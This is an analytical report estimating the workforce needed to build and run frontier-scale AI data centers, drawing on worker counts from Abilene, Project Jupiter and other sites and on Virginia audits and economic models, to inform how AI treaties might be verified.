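# How many people it takes to build and run a frontier-scale AI data center

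## What is being counted, and why it matters

A frontier-scale AI data center is a site with enough AI chips to train a leading AI model, which currently requires roughly 100 megawatts to several gigawatts of power. Thousands of people build such a site and hundreds run it. Others work on it offsite, at utilities, permit offices and equipment makers. The practical reason for counting them is to estimate how many people would have to take part if a state or company built a large AI site in secret.

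Before relying on a treaty that limits AI, governments would want to know how many people it takes to build and run a frontier-scale data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check compliance, three of which draw on the people involved (whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work). How well those three work depends a good deal on whether 500 or 5,000 people know something about a secret data center. Yet workforce figures for the same site can differ several-fold, depending on what is counted.

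### The parts of a site

From outside, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except for the equipment around it. Electricity arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers step the voltage down. Some sites also generate their own power. At least three of the seven US locations of Stargate, the project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will run on-site natural gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks large AI sites through satellite images, permits and company statements.) Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the buildings in case the main supply fails. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 of these generators.

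The server halls inside are filled with racks, which are cabinets of computers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which pipes carry to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. A modern AI site therefore needs a large cooling plant, most of which has to be outdoors.

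Fiber-optic links connect the site to the outside world. A separate, much denser back-end network connects the chips to one another so that thousands of them can work on a single training job.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centers from factories and warehouses in satellite images by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The method has gaps, since some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and an image often doesn't show who uses the chips.

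### Megawatts and chips

A site's size is usually measured by its power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Both units describe the rate at which a site can use electricity, not the total energy it uses over a month or a year. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission.

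Each site has two power figures, which people often confuse. Facility power is the total the site can draw. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, and most of the rest goes to cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50 percent above IT power. For example, the developer Vantage says the campus it is building for Stargate in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. The gap is large there because Texas summers are hot and the cooling system uses more electricity to save water. A hypothetical crew of 4,000 on that campus would come to 2.9 workers per megawatt of IT power, but only 2 per megawatt of facility power. Staffing comparisons between sites therefore need to use the same power figure for each.

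Because chips differ so much in speed, computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. At Stargate's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, each of the eight buildings is planned to hold 50,000 newer Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those 400,000 chips equal about 1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 per chip. Power and computing capacity are closely linked, so a site's computing capacity can be estimated from its power.

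The largest site that Epoch AI tracked at the end of November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. With cooling and losses, that implies 1.5 to 1.9 GW at the substation. Abilene had 824 MW of IT power. These figures go out of date quickly. Weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. It also projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW by 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

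Epoch AI's figures for IT power are also estimates, and it expects them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A ratio of workers to megawatts that uses these figures includes that error, even if the workers were counted carefully.

"Data center" can also mean either a single building or a whole campus. Epoch AI uses the term for any group of buildings that are near one another, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator. JLARC counts buildings and sites separately, and reports about 340 buildings on 150 sites in Virginia. A headcount for one building is of little use for estimating the workforce on a campus of eight without knowing how many of the buildings are under construction at once.

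### From plans to operation

Building a data center starts with office work. Land agents look for a site with enough power nearby, and the developer files an interconnection request, an application to a utility or grid operator for a large new power supply. Architects and engineers design the buildings and the electrical and cooling systems. In the United States, local officials then review applications for building, water and air-quality permits. The air-quality permits are needed because diesel generators pollute. Classet, a vendor that publishes guidance on construction staffing, estimates three to six months for choosing a site, six to twelve for design and six to eighteen for permits.

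Earthworks take up roughly the first three months on site. Surveyors mark out the site, equipment operators clear and level it, and laborers and concrete crews put in the foundations and the substation pad. The workforce is still a fraction of its later size.

Crews then build the shell, which consists of a steel frame, concrete walls and a roof. On a single building, this happens around months three to six, judging from when the next trades arrive.

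Electrical and mechanical installation follows, bringing more workers to the site. Electricians run cable and connect the power equipment and generators, while pipefitters and heating and cooling technicians install the chillers and pipework. Opendock, a vendor that writes about deliveries to building sites, places the cooling work in months six to twelve, overlapping with the power work. The two groups often share cramped rooms and have to wait for each other. Equipment makers also send their own technicians, called field engineers, to install and test their machines.

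Racks and network cabling arrive between about months 10 and 18 on Opendock's schedule. Technicians roll the racks into place, connect them to power and coolant, and wire up the back-end network. If the 50,000 chips in one Abilene building sit in racks of 72, that building needs about 700 racks. Epoch AI allows less time, with a default of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for interior fit-out, racks and network combined.

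Before the handover, specialists commission the data center by testing the power, cooling and control systems together, including how they behave when something fails. Classet allows three to six months for this. The operating staff then take over: facility managers, engineers and data technicians, along with contract electricians, pipefitters and security guards who work at the site full-time.

Classet's ranges, which include 12 to 24 months for construction, add up to between two and a half and five and a half years if the stages run one after another, but builders in a hurry overlap them. JLARC gives 12 to 18 months to construct one building and five years or more for a full campus. Work at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and by April 2026 an estimated four of the eight buildings were running while the other four were still under construction. SpaceXAI's first Colossus site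 reportedly took 122 days, after the company had been told to expect two years.

On a campus, earthmovers may be clearing ground for one building while electricians wire a second and operators run a third, so the stages do not neatly separate the people who see bare ground from the people who see servers. This overlap can also reduce the total headcount, because the same electrician can move from building to building for years.

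### One site, five numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much accurate figures for the same project can differ. Suppose a one-building site takes 18 months to build. Earthworks take 200 people four months, and the shell takes 500 people another four. Electrical and mechanical installation then takes 1,500 people six months, and servers and commissioning take 650 people the last four. Multiplying each crew's size by its months on site gives 800 + 2,000 + 9,000 + 2,600 = 14,400 person-months of work.

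| Measure | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 14,400 person-months over 18 months | 800 |
| Person-years | 14,400 person-months divided by 12 | 1,200 |
| Peak headcount | the largest crew on site at one time | 1,500 |
| Cumulative headcount | 14,400 person-months divided by an average stay of 4 months | 3,600 |
| "Jobs created" | 3,600 people, plus 0.7 indirect jobs for each | about 6,100 |

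Peak headcount is the easiest to observe, since it is the number of people on the site on its busiest day. Cumulative headcount is the number of different people who ever worked there, and it depends heavily on turnover. If the average stay in the example drops from four months to three, the total rises from 3,600 to 4,800 for the same amount of work. If each stage had a new crew and nobody left before their stage ended, the total would be 2,850. It can't be lower than the peak of 1,500, and it would equal the peak only if the same people could do the work of every stage, from pouring concrete to wiring generators.

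A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, or 2,000 hours. It is useful for comparing sites but a poor guide to how many people worked on them. JLARC notes that data center crews often work more than 40 hours a week. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks supplies one and a half person-years. At those hours, the crews in the example would supply 1,800 person-years over the same 18 months instead of 1,200, with the same number of people.

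"Jobs created" is the loosest of these measures. It may include indirect jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending, such as those at a diner where pipefitters eat lunch. The factor of 0.7 in the table comes from Virginia, where University of Virginia economists estimated for JLARC that data centers supported 59,000 jobs a year in the construction phase. Of these, 35,000 were direct jobs (about 28,000 construction workers and 7,000 people who made or installed computing equipment), and 24,000 were in supporting sectors. The economists modeled these figures from the industry's average yearly spending rather than counting workers. Because the figures are annual, an electrician who spends three years working on Virginia data centers would be counted three times if the years were added together.

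The multiplier can be far larger. The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, credited American data centers with more than 600,000 direct workers in 2023 and 4.7 million jobs in total, or nearly eight jobs for each direct one. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, calls employment the most misused statistic in the state's data center debate. Its main complaint is that about four-fifths of the 74,000 jobs in Virginia's headline figure are temporary, with 59,000 in construction and only 15,000 in operations.

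Cumulative headcount matters most for secrecy, because a worker who left after six weeks can still talk. It also takes the most work to establish. JLARC's figure of about 1,500 workers on site is for the height of construction, and converting it to a count of different people requires knowing how long each worker stayed. Even a perfect cumulative count would leave out the engineers who drew the plans and the utility staff who arranged the power, some of whom may never have visited the site.

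## Worker counts reported from named construction sites

Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, has an unusually long public record of worker counts, nearly all from Crusoe, which is developing the site, and Oracle, which owns the chips there. The counts rise from about 1,000 in January 2025 to 9,000 in the summer of 2026, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### The Abilene counts

Crusoe began construction in June 2024. By January 2025, it had over 1,000 construction workers on site, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). It was then working on only two of the eight buildings. When Crusoe (2025) announced the start of the other six in March, about 2,000 people were working there daily, and the company expected nearly 5,000. AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout* reported more than 3,000 workers a day around mid-2025.

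The best-known figures date from September 23, 2025, when OpenAI and Oracle showed the Abilene site to the press. AP reported that more than 6,000 workers commuted there each day, and *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) gave a crew of 6,400. Both numbers probably come from a fact sheet of the same day, in which Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers "on site every day". (The fact sheet is marked "Confidential – Oracle Internal", but it is on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman who attended the event.) W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reported that in November Crusoe thanked 7,000 people who came to Abilene every day.

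From 2026 the wording becomes less clear. In March, *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, by the Oracle executive Pitcock (2026), said that more than 8,000 construction workers had "supported the project to date", which sounds like a cumulative headcount. On June 25, *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, by Pitcock's colleague Souders (2026), gave nearly 20 million worker hours and "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date", which sounds more like a peak. The same day, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), in TIME magazine, reported that some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours, and attributed both numbers to Oracle. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reported that by August Oracle's representatives spoke of 9,000 "construction jobs".

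### Hours per megawatt

The total of 20 million hours is more useful than any of the headcounts because turnover doesn't affect it. To apply it to other sites, one has to divide it by the Abilene campus's power capacity, for which published figures range from 824 MW to 1.5 GW.

The lowest figure is for IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts at 103 MW for each of the eight buildings, or 824 MW in all. Crusoe's 1.2 GW is the size of the grid connection, so it counts as facility power. It is 46 percent above the IT figure, near the top of the range that Epoch AI allows for cooling and losses. AP's figure of about 900 MW for the eight buildings is harder to classify. It is only 9 percent above the IT figure, so it may be a rough estimate of what the computers use.

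The 1.5 GW figure in Construction Digest covers a larger project of ten buildings, with the third phase due in December 2027. Newsday reported that OpenAI and Oracle had considered the expansion for themselves, but OpenAI declined it and Microsoft took over the two extra buildings. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 MW of IT power for those two. Adding the 824 MW for the original eight gives 1,496 MW, so the 1.5 GW is probably IT power too. The hours and headcounts appear to cover only the eight-building campus, for which the right facility power figure is 1.2 GW.

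Twenty million hours is 10,000 person-years. Divided over 1.2 GW, that is about 16,700 hours, or 8.3 person-years, per megawatt of facility power and about 24,300 hours per megawatt of IT power.

These ratios are minimums because in June 2026 only four buildings were running and crews were still fitting out the other four. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started up around November 1. If between 4,500 and 9,000 people worked 50-hour weeks until then, they added roughly 4 to 8 million hours. That would bring the total to between 24 and 28 million hours, or 20,000 to 24,000 per megawatt of facility power.

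Some of this work would be unnecessary at another site. Abilene has a gas-fired power plant with ten turbines next to the data halls, and Oracle doesn't say whether its total includes the people who built the plant. It also doesn't say whether "worker hours" covers managers or the technicians who installed the servers.

### Why 8,000 is probably a peak

If 8,000 people had worked all 20 million hours, they would have averaged 2,500 hours each, which is 42 weeks at 60 hours a week or more than 62 weeks at 40. That is hard to believe as an average for everyone who ever worked on the site, though an individual could easily do it, and one of the electricians Chow interviewed did work 60-hour weeks. About 7,000 people were already coming in every day in November 2025. If only a little over 8,000 had ever worked there by the following March, hardly more than 1,000 could have left since the project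 began, even though the work had moved from clearing land to wiring data halls.

The hours also provide a check on the daily counts. Multiplying the average crew between reported dates by the months that passed gives a rough total for the labor on site:

| Period | Months | Average crew | Worker-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to January 2025 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| February to mid-March 2025 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
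| Mid-March to June 2025 | 3.5 | 2,500 | 8,750 |
| July to September 2025 | 3 | 4,700 | 14,100 |
| October to mid-November 2025 | 1.5 | 6,700 | 10,050 |
| Mid-November 2025 to June 2026 | 7.5 | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 25 | about 4,000 | about 99,000 |

Each average assumes that the crew grew steadily from one reported count to the next. The last row matters most and is the least certain, because it assumes the crew grew from 7,000 to 9,000 over the winter and spring. Dividing 20 million hours by 99,000 worker-months gives about 200 hours a month, or 47 hours a week. If the crew had stayed at 7,000 after November, the average would be 50 hours a week. Both figures are plausible for people on 50- and 60-hour schedules who take some time off.

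The daily counts are consistent with the hours, and Oracle's figures of 8,000 and 9,000 are probably the next two daily counts in the same series. They are peak headcounts, or close to it. The total number of people who have worked at Abilene must be higher, but Oracle doesn't appear to have published it.

### How many different people

Two other sites have both kinds of count. One is Project Jupiter, the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle will occupy and equip for OpenAI. According to the local news site Searchlight New Mexico, Oracle reported to the county that the project had 2,105 construction jobs as of June 30, 2026, and that 5,969 people had worked on construction by then, so almost two-thirds of them had already left.

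The workers' stays were short. *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) reports that they had logged more than 2 million hours by the end of July, and that 600 more people had joined during the month. That is about 300 hours per person, or six weeks at 50 hours a week. The average will rise, because many of those people were still working there. But it fits what workers and contractors told a visiting state legislator, that they come for a couple of weeks and then go on to another job.

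The other site is Fairwater, Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft (2026) says nearly 10,000 construction workers built the first facility there over two years. According to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, more than 3,000 were on site on the busiest day. The cumulative headcount was therefore about 3.3 times the peak, while at Project Jupiter it is 2.8 times the current crew.

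At those ratios, Abilene's peak of 9,000 would mean that 25,000 to 30,000 different people had worked there, staying three to four months on average. The true number could be lower, because an electrician who finished the first of the eight similar buildings had good reason to stay for the next. If the average stay was six months, about 16,500 people have worked there, which is still almost twice the number that Oracle publicizes.

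A government that hoped to hide a site like Abilene would have to rely on perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 construction workers keeping quiet, even after most of them had left for other jobs.

### Counts at other sites

The worker count for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, comes from people who live nearby. Arianna Hunt (2026) reports that the town has fewer than 2,000 people and that more than twice that many workers passed through it daily at the height of construction, which suggests a crew of about 4,000. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site's IT power at 1,037 MW in October 2026. That is about 1,400 MW of facility power, assuming a mid-range allowance for cooling and losses.

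The crew size at Stargate's site in Saline Township, Michigan, can only be estimated from the hours worked. The contractor, Walbridge (2026), reported more than 200,000 union trade hours and "hundreds" of tradespeople on site in early May. By September 28 the total had reached one million hours, according to Oracle's *AI Data Centers*. The increase of about 800,000 hours over 21 weeks averages 38,000 a week, equivalent to about 760 people working 50 hours each or 950 working 40. Global Construction Review's *Ground breaks on $16bn AI data centre in Michigan* reported that the developers had promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs for the 1 GW campus, so most of that crew had yet to arrive.

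Stargate's Abu Dhabi site had 3,500 workers in October 2025, according to The Circuit's *UAE’s Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S*. Two months later The National (2025) reported more than 5,000 and attributed them to a 200 MW first phase. That would be 25 workers per megawatt, compared with roughly 5 at Abilene, which had just over 1,000 workers for a first phase of about the same size in January 2025. Gulf contractors may use more labor and less machinery than Texan ones. Many of the 5,000 may also have been laying foundations for the rest of the 1 GW cluster, in which case the ratio falls to 5.

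Project Jupiter's capacity is uncertain. Its developers first applied for permits to build 2.8 GW of gas-fired generation, according to the Albuquerque Journal, and have since switched to fuel cells. On-site generation usually includes some spare capacity, so the data halls will probably draw less than 2.8 GW.

In the table below, "observed" counts are reports of people already at work, and "promised" counts are forecasts. Most observed counts came from the company building the site, and no outsider had checked them. The ratios use facility power where it can be determined from the sources. Where a developer doesn't specify which kind of power it means, they use the developer's own figure.

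| Site | Date | Capacity (MW) | Workers | Workers per MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | June 2026 | 1,200 | up to 9,000 | 7.5 | Observed |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Height of construction | about 1,400 | about 4,000 | 2.9 | Observed, from a local comparison |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Daily peak, first phase | – | over 3,000 | – | Observed |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | July 2026 | up to 2,800 | over 2,700 | 1.0 | Observed, still growing |
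| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Summer 2026 | up to 2,800 | over 7,000 | 2.5 | Promised |
| Stargate Michigan | May to September 2026 | 1,000 | 760 to 950 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Inferred from hours, still growing |
| Stargate Michigan | March 2026 | 1,000 | 2,500 to 3,000 | 2.5 to 3.0 | Promised |
| Vantage Frontier, Texas | September 2025 | 1,400 of IT power, about 2,000 of facility power | over 5,000 | 3.6 (IT power), 2.5 (facility power) | Promised, includes operating staff |
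| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | July 2026 | 5,000 | over 7,500 | 1.5 | Promised |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | December 2025 | 200 (first phase) | over 5,000 | 25 | Observed |

Frontier has two ratios because Vantage's figure of 1.4 GW is for IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Fairwater has no ratio because its worker counts are for the first phase, while Epoch AI's projection of 2,263 MW is for the site in 2028.

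Abilene needed two to five times as many workers per megawatt as developers promise for other large American sites. Part of the gap comes from dividing the number of workers by a site's total planned power. Meta will build its 5 GW in stages, so 7,500 people will never be working on all of it at once. Abilene's 2,000 workers in March 2025 likewise came to 1.7 per megawatt of the planned campus but nearly 10 per megawatt of the first two buildings. The power under construction at one time is therefore a better basis for estimating crew size than the total planned power. In September 2025 Abilene had 6,400 workers and seven unfinished buildings, or about 9 workers per megawatt of those buildings' IT power and 6 per megawatt of their facility power.

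A 1 GW site would therefore need roughly 2,500 to 7,500 workers at the peak of construction. The upper end is better supported because it comes from a campus that is nearly complete.

### Forecasts and what happened to them

Forecasts have mostly turned out too low. Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 workers at Abilene and ended up with as many as 9,000. The builders of Project Jupiter first predicted 2,000 construction workers. The figure rose to 2,500 in Oracle's September 2025 fact sheet and about 4,000 by January, when Oracle (2026) said the campus would exceed its original forecasts. Oracle raised it again to more than 7,000 in a press release that summer.

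Meta made a similar change in Louisiana. At the end of 2025, Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reported that the project had supported 3,700 construction workers to date and would reach a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. In July 2026 the company raised the expected peak to more than 7,500, according to ConstructConnect (2026), but it also announced an expansion to 5 GW, which explains at least some of the increase. At Abilene the plan stayed at eight buildings and 1.2 GW, so the original forecast was wrong.

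Developers have some reason to give low job estimates at first, because they negotiate tax breaks with local governments early on and a smaller number is easier to meet. For example, the 57 permanent jobs promised for one Stargate site in Abilene were only a guaranteed minimum.

Other forecasts appear to come from a formula. Microsoft (2025) expected its new data centers in Wisconsin to take 12.1 million work hours and more than 2,960 jobs at peak. For Texas, the company estimated 11.8 million hours and 2,892 jobs, as Gizmodo reported. Dividing hours by jobs gives almost exactly 4,080 in both cases, which is two years of work at 2,040 hours a year, so Microsoft apparently calculated one number from the other. If so, its "peak" is an average crew over two years, and the busiest day would have many more workers. The 2,960 is also close to the "more than 3,000" that Microsoft reports as Fairwater's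 actual peak. That figure may come from the same calculation, which would make the ratio of 3.3 between Fairwater's cumulative and peak headcounts less reliable.

Vantage originally said its Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, would employ more than 5,000 people in construction and operations combined, according to Connect CRE's *Vantage Launching $25B Data Center Campus Near Abilene*. Oracle repeated this total in its fact sheet and said more than 1,600 of the jobs would be permanent, which would leave about 3,400 for construction. Six months later, Pitcock listed 5,000 construction jobs for the same site. Either the plan had grown or someone had mislabeled the combined total as construction jobs.

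### Why fast schedules need bigger crews

A person on 50-hour weeks works about 2,600 hours a year. At that rate, 20 million hours of work takes 7,700 people one year, 3,850 people two years or 1,900 people four years. Halving the schedule doubles the average crew even if everyone works as efficiently as before. In practice, crowding slows people down and raises the total hours.

The peak is also higher because much of the work happens at the same time. Abilene's crew averaged about 4,000 over the 25 months to June 2026 and peaked at more than twice that. Crusoe started six buildings in one phase in March 2025, so several of them needed electricians and pipefitters in the same months. Building them one after another would have required a much smaller crew.

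Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings each took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, so building eight in sequence would take more than ten years. Each would need around 3 million hours of labor, or an average crew of about 900. If the work were bunched as it was at Abilene, the crew would peak at about 2,000.

A secret builder could therefore cut the number of people on site at one time by more than three-quarters, but it would finish its data center about eight years later. The total number of people who ever work on the site might hardly change, because a slower schedule reduces it only if the builder can keep the same crew from one building to the next. A state that could assign workers to the site for years would find this easier than a company that hires through subcontractors.

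Longer working weeks reduce the number of workers a site needs. An electrician and union activist told Chow that 60-hour weeks have become common on data center projects, and the smaller headcount may be one reason. The supply of workers also limits headcount. A truck driver who delivered equipment to a second Stargate site in Abilene in March 2026 says another worker told him the site was understaffed. A reported peak is sometimes the number of people a contractor could find, which may be fewer than it wanted.

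### Where the workers live

Where thousands of temporary workers live in a purpose-built camp, the number of beds provides a check on the headcount. The published accounts of Abilene instead describe workers living in ordinary houses and apartments. When AP's reporter visited in September 2025, hand-made signs along the roads to the site advertised "move-in-ready" homes with one to six bedrooms, and one sign offered discounts to "AI workers".

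No count of beds is available, so the nearest substitute is the effect on the local housing market. Hunt and colleagues found that the average rent in Abilene had risen by nearly 50 percent in a year to almost $2,600 a month, higher than in Austin. One tenant said his landlord had declined to renew his lease in order to turn the house into a $7,000-a-month Airbnb. In June 2026 Abilene Christian University said that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live, and it planned to reopen an old residence hall. The city's homeless shelter was getting calls from data center workers looking for apartments and from others who had lost their data center jobs and were stranded.

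All this fits a workforce in the thousands. If 6,000 of the 9,000 workers came from outside the area and shared three to a house, they would need 2,000 houses, which is a lot for a city of somewhat over 100,000 people that was already short of housing. But 4,000 outsiders sharing two to a house would need just as many, so rents don't show whether the crew was 6,000 or 9,000. Rents also reflect demand from other projects, such as Frontier, which Vantage is building just northeast of Abilene, and Microsoft's two buildings next door to the original campus.

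A 20-year-old Project Jupiter worker from Phoenix told Searchlight New Mexico that his apartment complex in El Paso, across the Texas line, was full of construction workers. He was one of more than 100 people at a safety orientation for new workers that day. License plates in the employee parking lot came from as far away as Iowa, Mississippi and the Mexican state of Tamaulipas.

Housing workers in a camp inside the fence would let someone building in secret avoid the rent increases and the roadside signs. But the builder would need more people to build the camp, cook the meals and run the buses, and would have to trust them too.

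### The limits of announcements and press tours

Similar worker counts in several news reports can look like independent confirmation even when they all come from one source. In September 2025, police escorted journalists to the half-finished complex, and guides led them through halls filled with chips. Goldman called the event a "carefully crafted media showcase". Reporters on the tour could confirm that the site was huge and busy, but they could not tell a crew of 4,000 from one of 6,400, so the headcounts published the next day were only as reliable as Oracle's figures.

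Satellite images could supply a count that doesn't depend on the company's own figures. Epoch AI already looks at parked cars to judge which of Abilene's buildings are finished. If workers came two to a car, a crew of 9,000 would fill 4,500 parking spaces, which would be easy to see from above. Buses and night shifts would complicate the count.

Companies also publish these numbers for a purpose. Souders gave the figure of nearly 20 million hours in a post defending Abilene's safety record against TIME's reporting. Injury rates are usually calculated per hour worked, so a higher total makes a site look safer. Oracle declined to give TIME the internal data behind its claim that incidents at Abilene were about 2.5 times rarer than the industry norm. The hours closely match the daily counts, which is some reassurance, but both came from companies with an interest in the project.

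The New Mexico numbers appeared while Oracle was seeking an air-quality permit there, and the county had attached a local-hiring strategy to the project's bonds. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told county commissioners that construction jobs had risen 34 percent since July (KRWG, *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter*, 2026). An increase of that size would bring the total to about 2,800 workers from the 2,105 jobs in the county report, or to about 3,600 from the 2,700 in Pitcock's post.

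Published headcounts also tend to miss people who work on site but aren't part of the construction crew. Two of the injured people in Chow's article were drivers who had come to Abilene to deliver concrete or electrical equipment, and a contractor's count may not include them. It may also leave out food vendors, inspectors and visiting engineers. Announcements rarely divide the total by trade, so 9,000 workers could include 1,000 electricians or 4,000.

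A company may not know exactly who is on its site. When Doña Ana County asked how many of Project Jupiter's 2,105 workers were local, Oracle identified 404 New Mexico residents but could not match about 1,600 of the records to a ZIP code. It had relied on workers to report their addresses voluntarily. Another developer, STACK, said workforce information went to the state's labor department every quarter, but when asked for it in August 2026, the department replied that it had no such records.

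## Official audits, employment statistics and labor forecasts

Nearly all headcounts for individual sites come from the companies building them. Studies that cover many sites could provide an independent check, but their results range from less than one worker per megawatt to more than 100, mostly because they count different things.

### Virginia's 1,500 workers

The most widely quoted figure is JLARC's estimate of about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction of one building. The state of Virginia paid for the study, but data center representatives gave JLARC's staff the number, and JLARC did not give the building's floor area or power capacity. In the same passage, JLARC gives the example of a 250,000-square-foot building that needs about 50 operating staff, but the representatives may have had a different building in mind for the construction figure.

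Other figures in JLARC's study allow a rough check of the 1,500-worker peak. JLARC's economists based their figure of 28,000 construction workers a year on spending that companies reported to the state for mid-2020 to mid-2023. Builders added over a quarter of Virginia's 63 million square feet of data center space in 2022 and 2023, or about 8 million square feet a year. Together, these figures imply 875 worker-years for a building of 250,000 square feet, or an average crew of roughly 900 over 12 months or 600 over 18 months. A peak of 1,500 would be about twice the average, a ratio similar to Abilene's. The periods don't match exactly, but the two estimates rest on different evidence and are compatible.

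Converting JLARC's 1,500 workers per building to workers per megawatt is riskier. Virginia's data centers use about 5,050 MW, or 80 watts per square foot, so an average building of 250,000 square feet would use only 20 MW. New buildings use more, but a single Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power. Abilene had about 900 workers per unfinished building in September 2025, and up to 2,250 by the following June if the whole crew was working on the last four buildings. JLARC's figure is between those two, even though the typical Virginia building uses much less power. Crew size may therefore depend as much on the number of buildings under construction as on their megawatts.

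JLARC's figure of about 1,500 workers is a peak for one building, but people who repeat it often change its meaning. WHRO (2024), a Virginia public broadcaster, reported it as the average number of people hired for each facility. The policy brief from George Mason University (2026) treats it as the maximum for a whole site, "up to about 1,500 at a single active site". Abilene has had more than six times that many workers. JLARC was describing an industry whose larger campuses needed 200 MW or somewhat more.

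### Models that multiply jobs

Economic models produce the largest figures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) estimates that a 50 MW data center supports more than 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction. The Chamber, a business lobby, ran the analysis using REMI PI+, a commercial model of regional economies. That is 104 jobs per megawatt, about 14 times the peak ratio at Abilene. At that rate, Abilene's 1.2 GW would have supported 125,000 jobs, roughly the population of the city.

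In models like these, the analyst enters a number of workers or an amount of spending, and the model adds the indirect jobs. For example, the data vendor Lightcast entered 1,000 construction jobs in Laredo, Texas, and got 1,443 jobs in total. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) explains that the 1,000 was a round number chosen from a range of 1,000 to 10,000 in other reports. The exercise is therefore not evidence of how many builders a data center needs.

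When an analyst enters spending into an economic model, as JLARC's economists did, even the number of direct jobs is an estimate. *The Economic Impact of a Data Center Development in Calvert County* (2026), which the Maryland Tech Council posted on its website, gives 3,769 direct jobs and more than 6,000 in total for one project. The direct jobs correspond to $1.47 billion of output, or one job for every $389,000. A model that converts dollars to jobs at a fixed rate would estimate more jobs if the builder paid more for the same switchgear.

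The Chamber's announcement doesn't separate on-site jobs from the rest. In Virginia, about two-fifths of the construction-phase jobs were indirect. If the same share applies to the Chamber's 5,200 jobs, about 3,100 are direct, which is still twice JLARC's peak for one building. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026) attributes 4,306 construction-phase jobs to a data center in Alaska and 7,032 to one in Colorado. Colorado's figure is 63 percent higher probably because its bigger economy keeps more of the spending inside the state, not because the same building takes more people to put up there.

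An earlier leaflet by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) gave the number of local workers for a typical data center under construction as 1,688. That is less than a third of the new figure and much closer to JLARC's.

Industry groups also paid for some of the national totals. According to PPC Land, a study by the accounting firm PwC, commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, found that data centers supported 5.5 million American jobs in 2024, up from 4.7 million in 2023. CBS News also reports a figure of 4.7 million, but that figure is a forecast of temporary construction jobs by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed. In Ohio, the state chamber of commerce's research foundation credited data centers with 69,500 jobs in 2025. The Times Leader's *New data center report draws questions of accuracy, independence* (2026) reported that others doubted both the number and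 the foundation's independence.

Some indirect jobs matter for secrecy, because people at a transformer factory may know where its products are going. But these totals also include waiters and shop assistants, who may know nothing about the data center.

### What county payrolls show

Payroll records are better evidence in one respect, because employers have to file them. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) uses a federal employment census that draws on unemployment-insurance records and covers about 95 percent of American jobs. Bahar works at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and Wright at the University of California, Merced. The Brookings Institution, another think tank, published a summary of their research.

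Their sample is 93 counties that got their first data center of more than 100,000 square feet between 2008 and 2024. They compared each one with a weighted average of counties that had no large data center, choosing the weights so that employment in both had followed the same path before the opening. They attributed any later gap to the data center. After six years, private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher than in the weighted average, and construction employment was 11 percent higher. In the median county, that meant about 4,400 more jobs, including 700 in construction.

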